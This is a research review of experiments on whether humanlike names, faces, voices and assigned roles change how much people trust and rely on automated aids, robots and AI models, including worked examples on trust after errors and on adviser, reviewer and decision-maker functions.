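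If people follow a machine because it seems competent, a name or face should make them follow it more when it suggests that the machine is good at the task. The doctor beside the diabetes advice and Iris's running commentary on the road could both have done this. The physician in the symptom checker is harder to explain, because a physician should have suggested expertise too. Kopka and colleagues suggest that people saw the symptom checker mainly as an app, whether or not it showed a physician, but they didn't ask participants how expert it seemed.

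### How large is the average effect?

Researchers have pooled experiments on humanlike design several times, and the average effects are positive. In 2007, Yee and colleagues combined 25 studies, mainly to test whether giving an interface a face matters. According to Pak and colleagues' summary, the correlation was 0.16 with people's subjective ratings and 0.09 with their performance. Squaring these correlations shows that a face accounted for about 2.6% of the variation in ratings and 0.8% of the variation in performance. (Pak and colleagues print the second figure as 0.008%, apparently a decimal-point error.) The two effects are roughly 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations.

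Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021), in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, pooled 78 studies of robots with around 6,000 participants. They found that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect overall. But most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot, and there was no benefit for task performance. Humanlike design helped consistently only with social robots.

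*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) is a more recent analysis that focuses on trust and has over three times as many participants. It combined 62 studies with 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between humanlike features and trust. The correlation was stronger for software than for physical robots, and stronger when people dealt with the machine remotely.

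In one of their comparisons, humanlike features were more strongly linked to trust when the machine was a kind of servant than when it was a collaborator. Adding a face might therefore increase trust less for software presented as a teammate than for software presented as an assistant. But this comparison is between different studies, and studies of collaborators may differ from studies of servants in many other ways.

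*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of research on chatbots, found that seeming human influences trust more in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and less in more individualistic societies. The negative reaction in Japan conflicts with this. Both findings could hold if Japanese users trust a chatbot that strikes them as human but dislike the particular name, emoji and chatty style the experimenters chose.

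None of these averages measures reliance itself, so the results of individual experiments are given here on a common scale, as differences in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour the humanlike version.

| Experiment | People per group | Stated trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues, students | 15 | +0.90 | +0.84 (dependence on the aid) |
| Pak and colleagues, older adults | 15 | −0.09 | +0.73 (dependence on the aid) |
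| Waytz and colleagues | About 33 | +0.3 | +0.68 (calm in a crash) |
| Kopka and colleagues | 160 and 173 | −0.01 | +0.06 (switching to the app's answer) |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | About 600 | No significant change | 0.00 (points entrusted) |

Effects on behaviour are smaller in the experiments with larger groups. We would expect this if the true effect is small and small experiments become well known when chance inflates their results. But the tasks also differ, so the pattern doesn't prove that explanation. The two experiments with large effects gave people time to get used to the machine, and in one of them people learned how often it was right. Still, a designer who has to guess the effect of a picture or a name should choose a figure much nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

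Describing a machine in human terms, without changing the machine, also does not increase trust overall. Inie (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products in either humanlike or technical language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in humanlike language, and the type of product seemed to matter more.

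### Did people take more wrong advice?

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that one of the most basic reasons people rely too much on a language model is that its output is humanlike. This is plausible, but the experiments on names, voices and faces offer little evidence either way. Waytz and colleagues did not report whether people followed Iris's suggestions, and the chatbot experiments collected ratings or points. Only the two medical experiments recorded how people responded to recommendations that could be wrong, and neither reports how often people accepted the wrong ones with and without the picture.

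In the diabetes experiment, somebody who accepted every suggestion would have answered 67% of the questions correctly, and people who saw the doctor averaged 65% or 66%. Relying more on the aid did them no visible harm, perhaps because it was right more often than they were when they worked alone. They could have accepted more of its wrong answers and made up for it by accepting more of its right ones. If the aid had been right less often than its users, seeing the doctor would probably have lowered their scores.

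In the symptom-checker trial, a panel of physicians had judged that self-care was enough for the man with itchy toes, who had athlete's foot. Of the 307 people who got this right at first, 235 (77%) changed their answer when the app advised seeking health care. Of the 187 who got it wrong, 149 (80%) accepted the app's correction. People therefore followed bad advice almost as readily as good advice (d′ of about 0.11). Because the app contradicted everyone, including the majority who were right, the share of correct answers fell from 62% to 45%.

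Those figures combine all three pictures, so we can't tell from them whether the physician picture made overreliance worse. But when people can barely tell good advice from bad, anything that makes them follow more advice will make them follow more of both. If the 2-point difference in following were real, the physician picture would probably have led about two more people in every hundred to give up a right answer, and about two more to correct a wrong one. The error was also mild, since seeing a doctor about athlete's foot is unnecessary but safe. People might look harder at advice to stay at home with chest pain.

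The voice experiment gives the most reason for concern about language models, because people who think an answer is more accurate may then accept it without checking. We don't know how many do. Humanlike language could also make people less forgiving. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of design choices for language models, cites research in which humanlike language raised expectations so much that a single failure left users angrier and less satisfied.

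## After an error, do people keep trusting a humanlike aid longer?

People expect mistakes from one another, so they might forgive a machine more readily if it seems human. De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, gave people advice that gradually got worse, and found that trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike. Later experiments offer much less support. A replication with 60 people found little sign of the effect, and in two experiments with industrial robots, trust fell after a failure whether the robot was presented as a named colleague or as a tool. Continued trust after an error is also useful only if the aid is still reliable enough to justify it.

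### The expectation that machines are perfect

Psychologists call the assumption that a machine will always work the perfect automation schema. People who hold it may conclude from a single mistake that the machine is useless, though most people don't draw that conclusion about a colleague. The schema implies that a mistake reduces trust in a machine more than the same mistake reduces trust in a person.

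The idea comes from the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her collaborators. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) examines why people often neglect automated aids and also often rely on them too much. In three experiments with nearly 275 students, her group compared reliance on automated and human aids in a visual detection task. The students said they preferred the automated aids, but they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. To explain the discrepancy, the researchers supposed that the students had expected the machine to be perfect. The students also tended to rely on themselves over either kind of aid, so the experiments don't show great faith in human advisers.

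*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises further experiments by Dzindolet's group that fit this account. People tended to think an aid trustworthy before they had used it, but after working with it they tended to neglect it, even when it outperformed them. They stopped neglecting it when they received continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own. Apparently, they had noticed the aid's errors but not that they made more themselves.

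The schema may be two beliefs. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that separates high expectations of automation from all-or-none beliefs, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were only weakly correlated. People with stronger all-or-none beliefs lost more trust after an error, but high expectations didn't predict the loss. Someone can therefore expect a machine to perform very well and still lose little trust when it makes a mistake.

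### Expert machines and expert people

If people hold machines to a higher standard, the label "expert" should make a machine's error even more damaging. Madhavan tested this in her 2005 doctoral thesis, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, and published on the subject with Douglas Wiegmann in 2007. Participants screened airline luggage with advice from a source described as either human or automated, and as either a novice or an expert. The advice was highly accurate for some participants and less accurate for others.

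When the adviser was a "novice", participants depended more on the machine than on the human. But when the "expert" machine made errors, they complied with it and relied on it significantly less than they did with the "expert" human. Errors apparently reduced dependence most when participants had expected a machine to perform well. Yet participants always reported more trust in the automation than in the human, a mismatch between reported trust and behavior like the one in Dzindolet's experiments.

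Expertise has a different effect when people can choose between a human and a machine. In *Who's the real expert here?*, participants picked a route for a military convoy threatened by roadside bombs, with advice from a human and a machine of unequal expertise. They favoured the human adviser, and preferred the machine only when it had much more expertise.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that newer findings contradict earlier ones, which also weakens the claim that people always judge machines more harshly. In one of the newer experiments, people worked closely with either a human partner or a humanlike robot on a building task. They trusted the robot less at the start, but their trust fell more sharply after a mistake by the human than after one by the robot.

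These results conflict on whether people are stricter with machines, but they fit together better if people are strict with whichever adviser they expected to do well. Madhavan's expert machine and the human builder both started with good reputations. On this reading, a human face or voice makes people more forgiving only if it lowers their expectations. It could also raise them, which would explain the angrier reactions to failure cited in *Humanizing Machines*.

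### Three advisers whose advice got worse

In three experiments, de Visser and colleagues varied how humanlike an adviser was and how it behaved. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar (a humanlike figure on a screen) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. The experiments tested two opposing theories. In the first, people apply the same social rules to computers as to other people, so the adviser's appearance should make little difference. In the second, people treat automation as a separate kind of thing and judge its errors by a different standard.

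The results favoured the second theory. De Visser's team reported that the more humanlike agents had greater "trust resilience", their term for resistance to a breakdown in trust. The difference was larger when participants faced more uncertainty. This makes sense, because someone who can't easily tell whether advice is wrong has to rely on their assumptions about the adviser.

Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tested the idea again with a language-learning task. Sixty participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. After each guess, they saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. Everyone worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Each agent's recommendations were 100% correct at first, then 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%.

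Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. This is a serious failure to replicate, though not a decisive one. If the words were divided evenly, each participant saw only six recommendations from each agent at each level of reliability. Participants also used all four agents, so disappointment with one may have affected how they judged the next. Participants in *Almost Human* may have had more time to form an impression of a single adviser, or the original effect may depend on details of its task that a vocabulary task doesn't share.

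### When is it good to lose trust slowly?

"Resilience" was not necessarily good in these two studies, because the advice really did get worse. Once an agent is wrong about every word, any remaining trust is misplaced. Losing trust slowly helps when a sound aid has made a rare mistake, but it does harm when the mistake is the first sign of a fault.

In an invented example, a screener works with a program that has been giving the right recommendation for 95 bags in 100. Her trust is her estimate of that number, and it starts at 95. Without the program she would be right about 80 bags in 100, so she follows it as long as her trust is at least 80 and otherwise works alone. Spot checks reveal one in five of the program's errors. Each error she learns about lowers her trust by 20 points if the program is plain software, but by only 4 if it has a name and a face. For simplicity, right answers don't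 restore any trust.

In the first case, the program is as reliable as before, and the spot checks have found one of its rare errors. In the second, the airport has installed new scanners whose images the program reads badly, and its reliability has dropped to 60.

| After the first known error | Sound program | Deteriorated program |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reliability | 95 | 60 |
| Trust, plain version | 75 (20 too low) | 75 (15 too high) |
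| Trust, humanlike version | 91 (4 too low) | 91 (31 too high) |
| Right decisions on the next 100 bags, plain version | 80 | 80 |
| Right decisions on the next 100 bags, humanlike version | 95 | About 73 |

With the plain version, the screener stops following the program after one known error, whether the program is sound or has deteriorated, and gets 80 bags right by herself. With the humanlike version, she keeps following it. If the program is sound, she makes 15 more right decisions than she would have alone. If it has deteriorated, she needs three more known errors before her trust drops below 80. These errors come every 12.5 bags on average, so she follows the program for another 37 or 38 bags and makes between 7 and 8 fewer right decisions than she would have alone.

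On these numbers, patience pays unless the program is more than twice as likely to have deteriorated as to be sound. The known error is itself evidence about that. A known error on any given bag has a probability of 0.40 × 0.2, or 8%, with the deteriorated program and 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, with the sound one. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of deterioration after the error = 8 × odds before it

The odds reach two to one if they were one to four beforehand. So the screener should give up on the program after a single known error if she already thought there was at least a one in five chance that the new scanners had upset it. If she had no reason to suspect a fault, she should wait for a second error. A friendly face gives her no reason to think that the first error is a symptom of a fault.

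An aid that is only 60% reliable could plausibly do harm. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that below about 70–75% reliability, people may do worse with an aid than without one. It also reports that people often underestimate imperfect aids, perhaps because they had hoped for perfection. If that is the usual mistake, losing trust more slowly would often help people judge the aid more accurately.

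Losing trust too fast can also harm cooperation. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play a game in which they carried boxes out of a house with a virtual robot. Some boxes were too heavy for one player. The half of the participants who saw the robot fail in the second round trusted and liked it less, and they became less dependable partners themselves.

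### Tom, Paul and the PR-5

Roesler and Onnasch (2020), in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*, had 44 people assemble imitation circuit boards from Lego bricks that a one-armed robot handed them in boxes. Some participants read that the robot was a colleague named Tom and saw moving eyes on its screen. The others read that it was a tool and saw the manufacturer's logo. The robot appeared to check the bricks in each box before handing it over. The first ten boxes were correct, but the eleventh and fourteenth of the 16 each contained a brick of the wrong colour.

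The wrong brick was either light grey instead of dark grey, a mistake a person might make, or bright pink. Roesler and Onnasch were testing the "easy-error" hypothesis from earlier work by Madhavan and others, that people lose more trust when a machine fails at something they would find easy. They expected people to forgive Tom for the light grey brick in particular.

Trust fell from 80 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100 after the errors, regardless of which brick was wrong. Participants weren't more lenient towards Tom, and averaged over the session, they rated his reliability at 74, compared with 83 for the tool, even though the two robots moved and erred identically. Trust was also higher for the tool, at 80 compared with 72, though this difference narrowly missed significance.

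Behaviour didn't follow the ratings. People didn't spend longer assembling and checking the boards after the errors, which they should have done if they had become suspicious. They had sped up by more than a quarter since the start and stayed at about that pace. Practice may have hidden some extra caution, but the robot's design made no significant difference to their speed.

Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, left out the eyes and varied only the written introduction. Fifty-one people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The robot pointed out each move. The introduction described it to some participants as a colleague called Paul, with humanlike characteristics, and to the others as a tool called PR-5. After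 three perfect rounds, the robot pointed to a wrong move, and participants had to press an emergency button.

That one error lowered average trust from 85 to 64 and the average rating of the robot's reliability from 94 to 66. Paul fared no better than PR-5. The reliability rating of 66 was too low whether participants counted moves or puzzles. A puzzle with four disks takes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 moves, so the robot had shown at least 45 right moves before its first wrong one, a success rate of about 98%. If participants counted finished puzzles instead, three to five good puzzles and one bad one would give a rate between 75% and 83%.

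This experiment could easily have missed a tendency to forgive Paul somewhat more than PR-5. Judging by the published statistics, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the losses of trust in the two robots differed by about 18 points, nearly as much as the whole average loss. Roesler had planned for a larger sample but ran out of time. In both robot experiments, participants also didn't see the "colleague" as more humanlike than the tool. The experiments show that an organisation can't count on a name and a job title to soften the reaction to a failure. They are weaker evidence about machines that people do see as humanlike.

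People don't always trust a robot less after it makes an error. Roesler and Onnasch describe an earlier experiment in which people found an industrial robot equally trustworthy whether it made no errors, one or two. In another, a social robot's errors made people think it less reliable, but they still followed its odd requests, such as pouring orange juice into a plant.

### Saying and doing

After an error, people may still think well of a humanlike agent without continuing to rely on it. Kulms and Kopp (2019) tested this in *More human-likeness, more trust?* with a cooperative task in which people and an agent made a series of decisions towards a shared goal. The agent was a computer, a virtual character or a human, and it gave better or worse advice. The research builds on *Trust in interdependent and task-oriented human-computer cooperation* (Kulms, 2018), which developed a Tetris-like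 puzzle game for studying trust between people and computers.

People gave the more humanlike agents higher trust ratings regardless of how good the advice was, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they took it. They could evidently tell good advice from bad well enough to act on the difference, but their trust ratings seemed to reflect how much they liked the agent.

If the same is true of an aid that deteriorates, trust resilience might show up mainly in questionnaires. Giving a scanner a face would then pose little risk to an airport, since screeners would stop following bad recommendations at the same point as they would without the face. But the face would also bring no benefit when a reliable scanner made a rare mistake.

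Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. In their experiment, 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from a system called SAM. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Giving SAM a humanlike robot face instead of a camera lens did not affect students' trust, how accurately they used its advice or how confident they were when they accepted it.

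A humanlike voice helped only when its tone carried information. For some students, SAM's voice rose at the end, as if asking a question, whenever that part of its answer was wrong. These students used its advice more accurately. Others heard the same rising and falling tones at random. They also found the voice more humanlike than a monotone, but they did no better. Carter and colleagues argue that a single unexpected failure can greatly reduce trust in an aid that is usually right. They expect any advantage from a humanlike appearance to fade as people learn what a machine can do. The experiment was easier for students than real use would be, since real systems can seldom identify exactly which of their answers are wrong.

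### Does an apology work better from a humanlike machine?

People try to win back trust after a failure by apologising, explaining what went wrong or promising to do better. Psychologists call this trust repair. In *Almost Human*, adding humanlike trust repair largely erased the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human. An agent's behaviour after an error may therefore matter more than its appearance, and designers who want people to be patient with a reliable aid may not need to make it look human.

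A 2025 experiment with about 510 people (*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*) examined online health consultations in which an AI doctor had failed. People who dealt with a humanlike version reported slightly more restored trust than those who dealt with a plainer one (averages of 4.03 and 3.72, a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations). The benefit of seeming human depended on whether people heard that the failure was caused by the AI or by something outside it. Emotional support also restored slightly more trust than information did (3.98 and 3.77).

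It isn't clear that this is a good thing. A patient has good reason to trust an AI doctor again if its maker has found and fixed the fault, but sympathy and a humanlike manner are not good reasons. The experiment measured reported trust, so it doesn't show whether patients would have followed the next piece of advice, or whether they should have.

### People who know that chatbots make mistakes

Dzindolet's students used computers at a time when a wrong answer usually meant that something had broken. Today's chatbots give wrong answers even when they are working normally, and their users know it. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) still holds that people commonly assume a machine is perfect, but only until they see it work or learn about its abilities in some other way. Its example is early ChatGPT users who trusted the output and later discovered that it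 had invented references. The assumption no longer applies to people who have since caught a chatbot inventing things.

People's comments about chatbot errors suggest that expectations now vary a good deal. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compared kinds of chatbot apology, categorized users' reactions to three types of error. When the chatbot had made something up, about 20% of responses accepted that AI can make mistakes, and another 20% made future trust depend on the AI's performance, but nearly 18% expressed a complete or lasting loss of trust. After an ordinary factual error, only 9% expressed such a loss, and 18% called the error minor.

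The 18% look like people with all-or-none beliefs, which predicted a loss of trust in the earlier questionnaire research. Perhaps experience with chatbots has lowered people's expectations without persuading everybody that a machine can be flawed and still useful. We can't tell from the comments, because there is no comparison with the same mistakes made under a human name. People also made these comments just after a chatbot had failed them, and many will have kept using it the next day.

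## Does the role given to a machine change how far people rely on it?

A machine's role can change how far people rely on it, but its part in the work seems to matter more than its title. In one experiment, students consulted a robot about equally often whether their instructions called it a supervisor, a peer or a subordinate. In another, radiologists who saw an AI's findings straight away agreed with it more than did those who had to record their own findings first, although both groups knew the AI by the same name.

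The robots Tom and Paul were both called "colleagues", which leaves their role vague, because a colleague may be a boss or an assistant and may give advice or make decisions. Rank is a machine's place in a hierarchy, as a subordinate, peer or supervisor. Function is its part in a decision. An adviser recommends an answer before the person decides, a reviewer comments on an answer the person has already given, and a decision-maker acts unless somebody overrules it. Rank doesn't determine function, since a machine called a supervisor may only give advice and one called a subordinate may send emails without asking anyone.

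### The same robot as supervisor, peer and subordinate

Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, tested the effect of rank with 292 students who worked, one at a time, in a mock parts depot. Each student read out a list of components to a partner called Chip, who said which cabinet and drawer held them and carried the bins. Chip was a man for a third of the students and a robot for the rest. The robot seemed to run itself, but the same man steered it from the next room and spoke through it. Half of the students who worked with the robot saw it with a face, hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap, and the other half saw the same machine in an angular silver casing.

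Chip's rank appeared only in the written instructions. The man used the same script for every student and didn't know which rank the student had read about, so the experiment separates any effect of rank from the effect of the partner's behavior.

The task included five problems. One drawer, for instance, held 11 bright green connectors when the list asked for 12. Hinds and colleagues scored from video how readily students consulted Chip when he had better information than they did. These are the averages for the two robots combined:

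| | Subordinate | Peer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the robot (1–5) | 4.51 | 4.60 | 4.41 |
| Own sense of responsibility (1–7) | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.74 |
| Credit given to the robot (1–7) | 4.47 | 4.39 | 4.08 |
| Blame given to the robot (1–7) | 3.13 | 3.07 | 3.83 |

The students noticed the titles. On a seven-point scale of how far they had led the work, they rated themselves 4.54 on average when Chip was a subordinate and 3.58 when he was a supervisor. Yet the supervisor's title made no significant difference to reliance. Hinds and colleagues had expected students to rely most on a supervisor, but the published figures suggest that the title could plausibly have raised reliance by about 0.1 points at most, and could have lowered it by 0.4.

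Students did give the robot, Chip, less credit for successes and clearly more blame for mistakes when it was presented as their supervisor. Some of this may come from the questionnaire, which replaced the word "partner" with "supervisor", so students may have answered partly about bosses in general. Hinds and colleagues also suggest that people resent a supervisor who lacks the skills for the role, and Chip could show little skill beyond knowing where the parts were.

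The robot's appearance did not significantly change how much students relied on it (4.60 for the humanlike robot and 4.42 for the machinelike one), but they felt less responsible for the task with the humanlike robot (4.64 compared with 5.02). They felt most responsible with a machinelike subordinate (5.24). Responsibility and reliance were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), so someone who feels less responsible doesn't necessarily rely on the machine more.

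This is some evidence against the idea that a humanlike partner makes people careless by sharing the blame, but the task was a poor test of carelessness. The score counted only moments when Chip had better information than the participant, so consulting Chip was always sensible and the score could not detect overreliance. The average score across all partners was also 4.58 out of 5, which left little room for a title to raise it. The experiment with managers does not fill this gap either, because it always presented ALEX-3 as a direct report, never as a peer or boss.

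### A robot that ran the experiment

A higher rank may make a machine less persuasive. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021), a humanoid robot called Pepper tried to change people's answers to difficult memory and attention tasks. Each person gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a study with 32 participants. Half of them met the robot Pepper as an authority, which invited them in and ran the whole session with no human in the room. The other half met a person, Saunderson, who led the session and said that Pepper was there to help. Pepper was about 60% persuasive as a helper, but when it was in charge it was about 45% persuasive with women and 25% with men.

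People usually defer more to human authorities, so the researchers had expected Pepper to be more persuasive as an authority figure, but it was less persuasive. Saunderson's explanation is that authority depends on legitimacy. People accept orders from someone who shares their goals and whom they trust to achieve them, and the participants had only just met Pepper. In the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, he also distinguishes formal authority, which comes from a role such as boss or teacher, from real authority. In the experiment, real authority meant control over money, and Pepper persuaded people more when it offered rewards than when it used penalties.

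The experiment doesn't isolate rank, though. Saunderson watched by camera as people in the authority group looked around for the missing human, and most were visibly uncomfortable at first. They may have resisted Pepper because the situation was strange. People in the other group may have followed it partly because a scientist had vouched for it. The difference between men and women comes from groups of perhaps eight people each, so it could easily be due to chance.

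Hinds and colleagues changed only the machine's title and found no significant effect on reliance. Saunderson and Nejat changed the whole situation and found a large drop in persuasion. The peer had the most influence in both experiments, though its lead in the parts depot was too small to draw a conclusion from. Neither experiment supports the idea that giving a machine a higher-ranking title will make people follow it more.

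### Who has to act to stop an error?

A machine's function can affect reliance by changing what the person sees first and what happens if the person does nothing. The airport program from the start of the report could have any of the three functions without a change to its software. As a reviewer, it shows nothing until the screener has decided, then flags bags for which its result differs. As an adviser, it shows "search" or "let through" beside the image. As a decision-maker, it moves bags along automatically unless the screener presses a button.

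| Function | What the person sees first | If the person does nothing | Error that passes most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Only the case | The person's own answer stands | The person's |
| Adviser | The case and the machine's answer | The case waits | The machine's, if accepting is easier than checking |
| Decision-maker | The machine's action | The machine's action stands | The machine's |

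Suppose the program misses a knife. If the program is a reviewer, its mistake does harm only if the screener had spotted the knife and then changes her mind. If it is an adviser, it may lead her to search the image less carefully, but she still has to approve the bag. If it is the decision-maker, the knife gets through unless she notices the mistake in time. Overreliance should therefore be lowest with a reviewer and highest with a decision-maker, and underreliance should be the reverse.

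Neither extreme is safer in itself. When the screener's attention lapses, a reviewer leaves her mistakes uncorrected and a decision-maker leaves its own.

### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, researchers calculate the weight of advice as follows:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Somebody who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. A final answer of 150 would give 1.25 because it goes past the advice, and one of 90 would give −0.25 because it moves away from it. If the advice matches the initial estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

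A weight of 0.5 isn't automatically balanced. If the person's errors and the machine's are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the advice this weight:

best weight = P² / (P² + M²)

P is the standard deviation of the person's errors, which measures their typical size, and M is the same for the machine. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight for the machine's estimate is 0.5. If the machine's errors are half as large, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Someone who weights the two estimates equally in that case relies on the machine too little.

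The measure needs people's initial answer before they see the machine's, so it works for a reviewer but not for an advisor whose recommendation they see at once. The usual names don't make this distinction clear. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses what psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which people make a prediction, see the AI's prediction and then make a final one. The AI is called an advisor, but by the definitions above it is a reviewer. An experiment that compares the two functions needs a measure that works for both, such as how often people's final answers agree with the machine's.

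### Before or after the radiologist's own reading

The best comparison of adviser and reviewer used professionals doing a version of their own job. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the company Mars to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and judge which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI rated how likely each finding was and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw these ratings with the image. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before they could see the ratings and revise it.

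Radiologists who saw the AI's ratings from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who gave their own diagnosis first. Comparing findings that the AI rated just above and just below 60% shows the flag's influence more directly, because the two sets were almost equally likely to be present. Radiologists who saw the ratings from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the line and 20% of those just below it. Those who diagnosed first reported 40% and 25%.

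Those who diagnosed first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, which was about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. They also found the AI less useful. Diagnosing first took no noticeable extra time.

Seeing the AI's output first helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The evidence is clearest for findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the researchers could be most confident of the correct answer.

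| Findings with a reliable correct answer | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.06 | 1.97 |
| Bias (c; lower means readier to accept) | −0.72 | −0.57 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two using the formulas of signal detection theory. Whether radiologists saw the AI's answer at once or made their own diagnosis first changed how ready they were to agree with the AI, but barely changed how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 91% when they saw the AI's answer at once and 90% when they made their own diagnosis first, while the AI alone reached 94%.

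With 19 people, none of these differences is conclusive. The gap between 71% and 65% is significant only by the lenient standard that Fogliato and colleagues had chosen, and it came almost entirely from findings that don't threaten the animal's life. For critical findings the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder when more was at stake. Earlier experiments with laypeople, which Fogliato and colleagues review, had mixed results. Answering first made predictions slightly more accurate in one, made no difference in another, and reduced acceptance of wrong advice in a third, which is why some designers use it for that purpose.

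*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar hazard on 122 questions about which an AI model was unsure. Help that showed people the model's leading answers made them much more accurate when the model was right, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when people worked on smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers.

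*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that analysed the options and one that played devil's advocate. Recommending was not always the most effective, and analysis may work better when the AI performs poorly. A plausible reason is that an analysis doesn't give people a wrong answer to accept.

### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

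In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared all three functions using the same language model. Their 243 participants played a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played one game with each kind of help. The "Advisor" proposed a move that the player could accept or change, the "Coach" commented on the player's draft move, and the "Delegate" made the move itself, which the player could not veto. On each turn, players chose whether to use the help.

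Players who asked the Advisor for an offer sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time. Only 30.5% of players changed their offer after hearing from the Coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their first decision 96% of the time, even if the Coach recommended the opposite.

Players cannot accept or reject a Delegate's offer afterwards, so their only decision about reliance is whether to use it. They used it for 48.5% of their offers. They consulted the Advisor more often, for 54.9% of offers, but they edited many of its proposals, so only about 39% of offers were sent as the model wrote them.

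When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach. But only the Delegate showed any sign of improving the results. Groups without AI achieved 54% of the greatest possible gain from trade. Access to the Delegate added about 8 percentage points, the Coach about 3 and the Advisor less than 1.

More reliance would have helped here, because the model was the better trader, but the 8-point difference is doubtful. It was no longer significant once Zhu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. It would also put the groups at about 62%, above the 59.5% that the model achieved in simulated games without people, so chance probably inflated the estimate. The time limit also favoured the Delegate. Each turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took about 11 seconds to respond, which left players less time to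 consider the Advisor's or Coach's responses.

### Letting an AI act

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in a quiz tournament in teams with AI "teammates". The tournament allowed a comparison of two functions for the AI, with the same people and the same AI systems in both. On some questions, an AI could buzz in and answer for its team without permission, and a wrong answer lost the team points. The players could stop this only by muting the AI for the rest of the game. On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' suggestions and then gave a final answer.

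When the AIs commented after the humans had answered, teams more often relied on them too little than too much. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from a correct suggestion, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases. When the AIs could act by themselves, teams more often let them continue too long. They muted an AI later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. The AIs were "teammates" throughout, but the more common mistake changed with their function, as expected from the difference in defaults.

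Gor and colleagues calculated the ideal moment to mute each AI with full knowledge of how it would perform, but a team usually has to see a few wrong answers before it has reason to mute one. Late muting may therefore reflect a lack of information more than too much trust. Early mutings were also further from the ideal moment than late ones, by about ten questions on average. Eight of the nine teams still scored more than they would have without muting any AI.

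Being able to intervene doesn't ensure that people do it well. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people a language-model agent that planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. Everyone then said whether they trusted the plan and the result.

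Involvement made almost no difference to trust calibration. In all four groups, people's trust in the result was justified in 64–66% of cases. People found flawed plans very hard to recognise, and only 3–27% distrusted a faulty plan, depending on the task and group.

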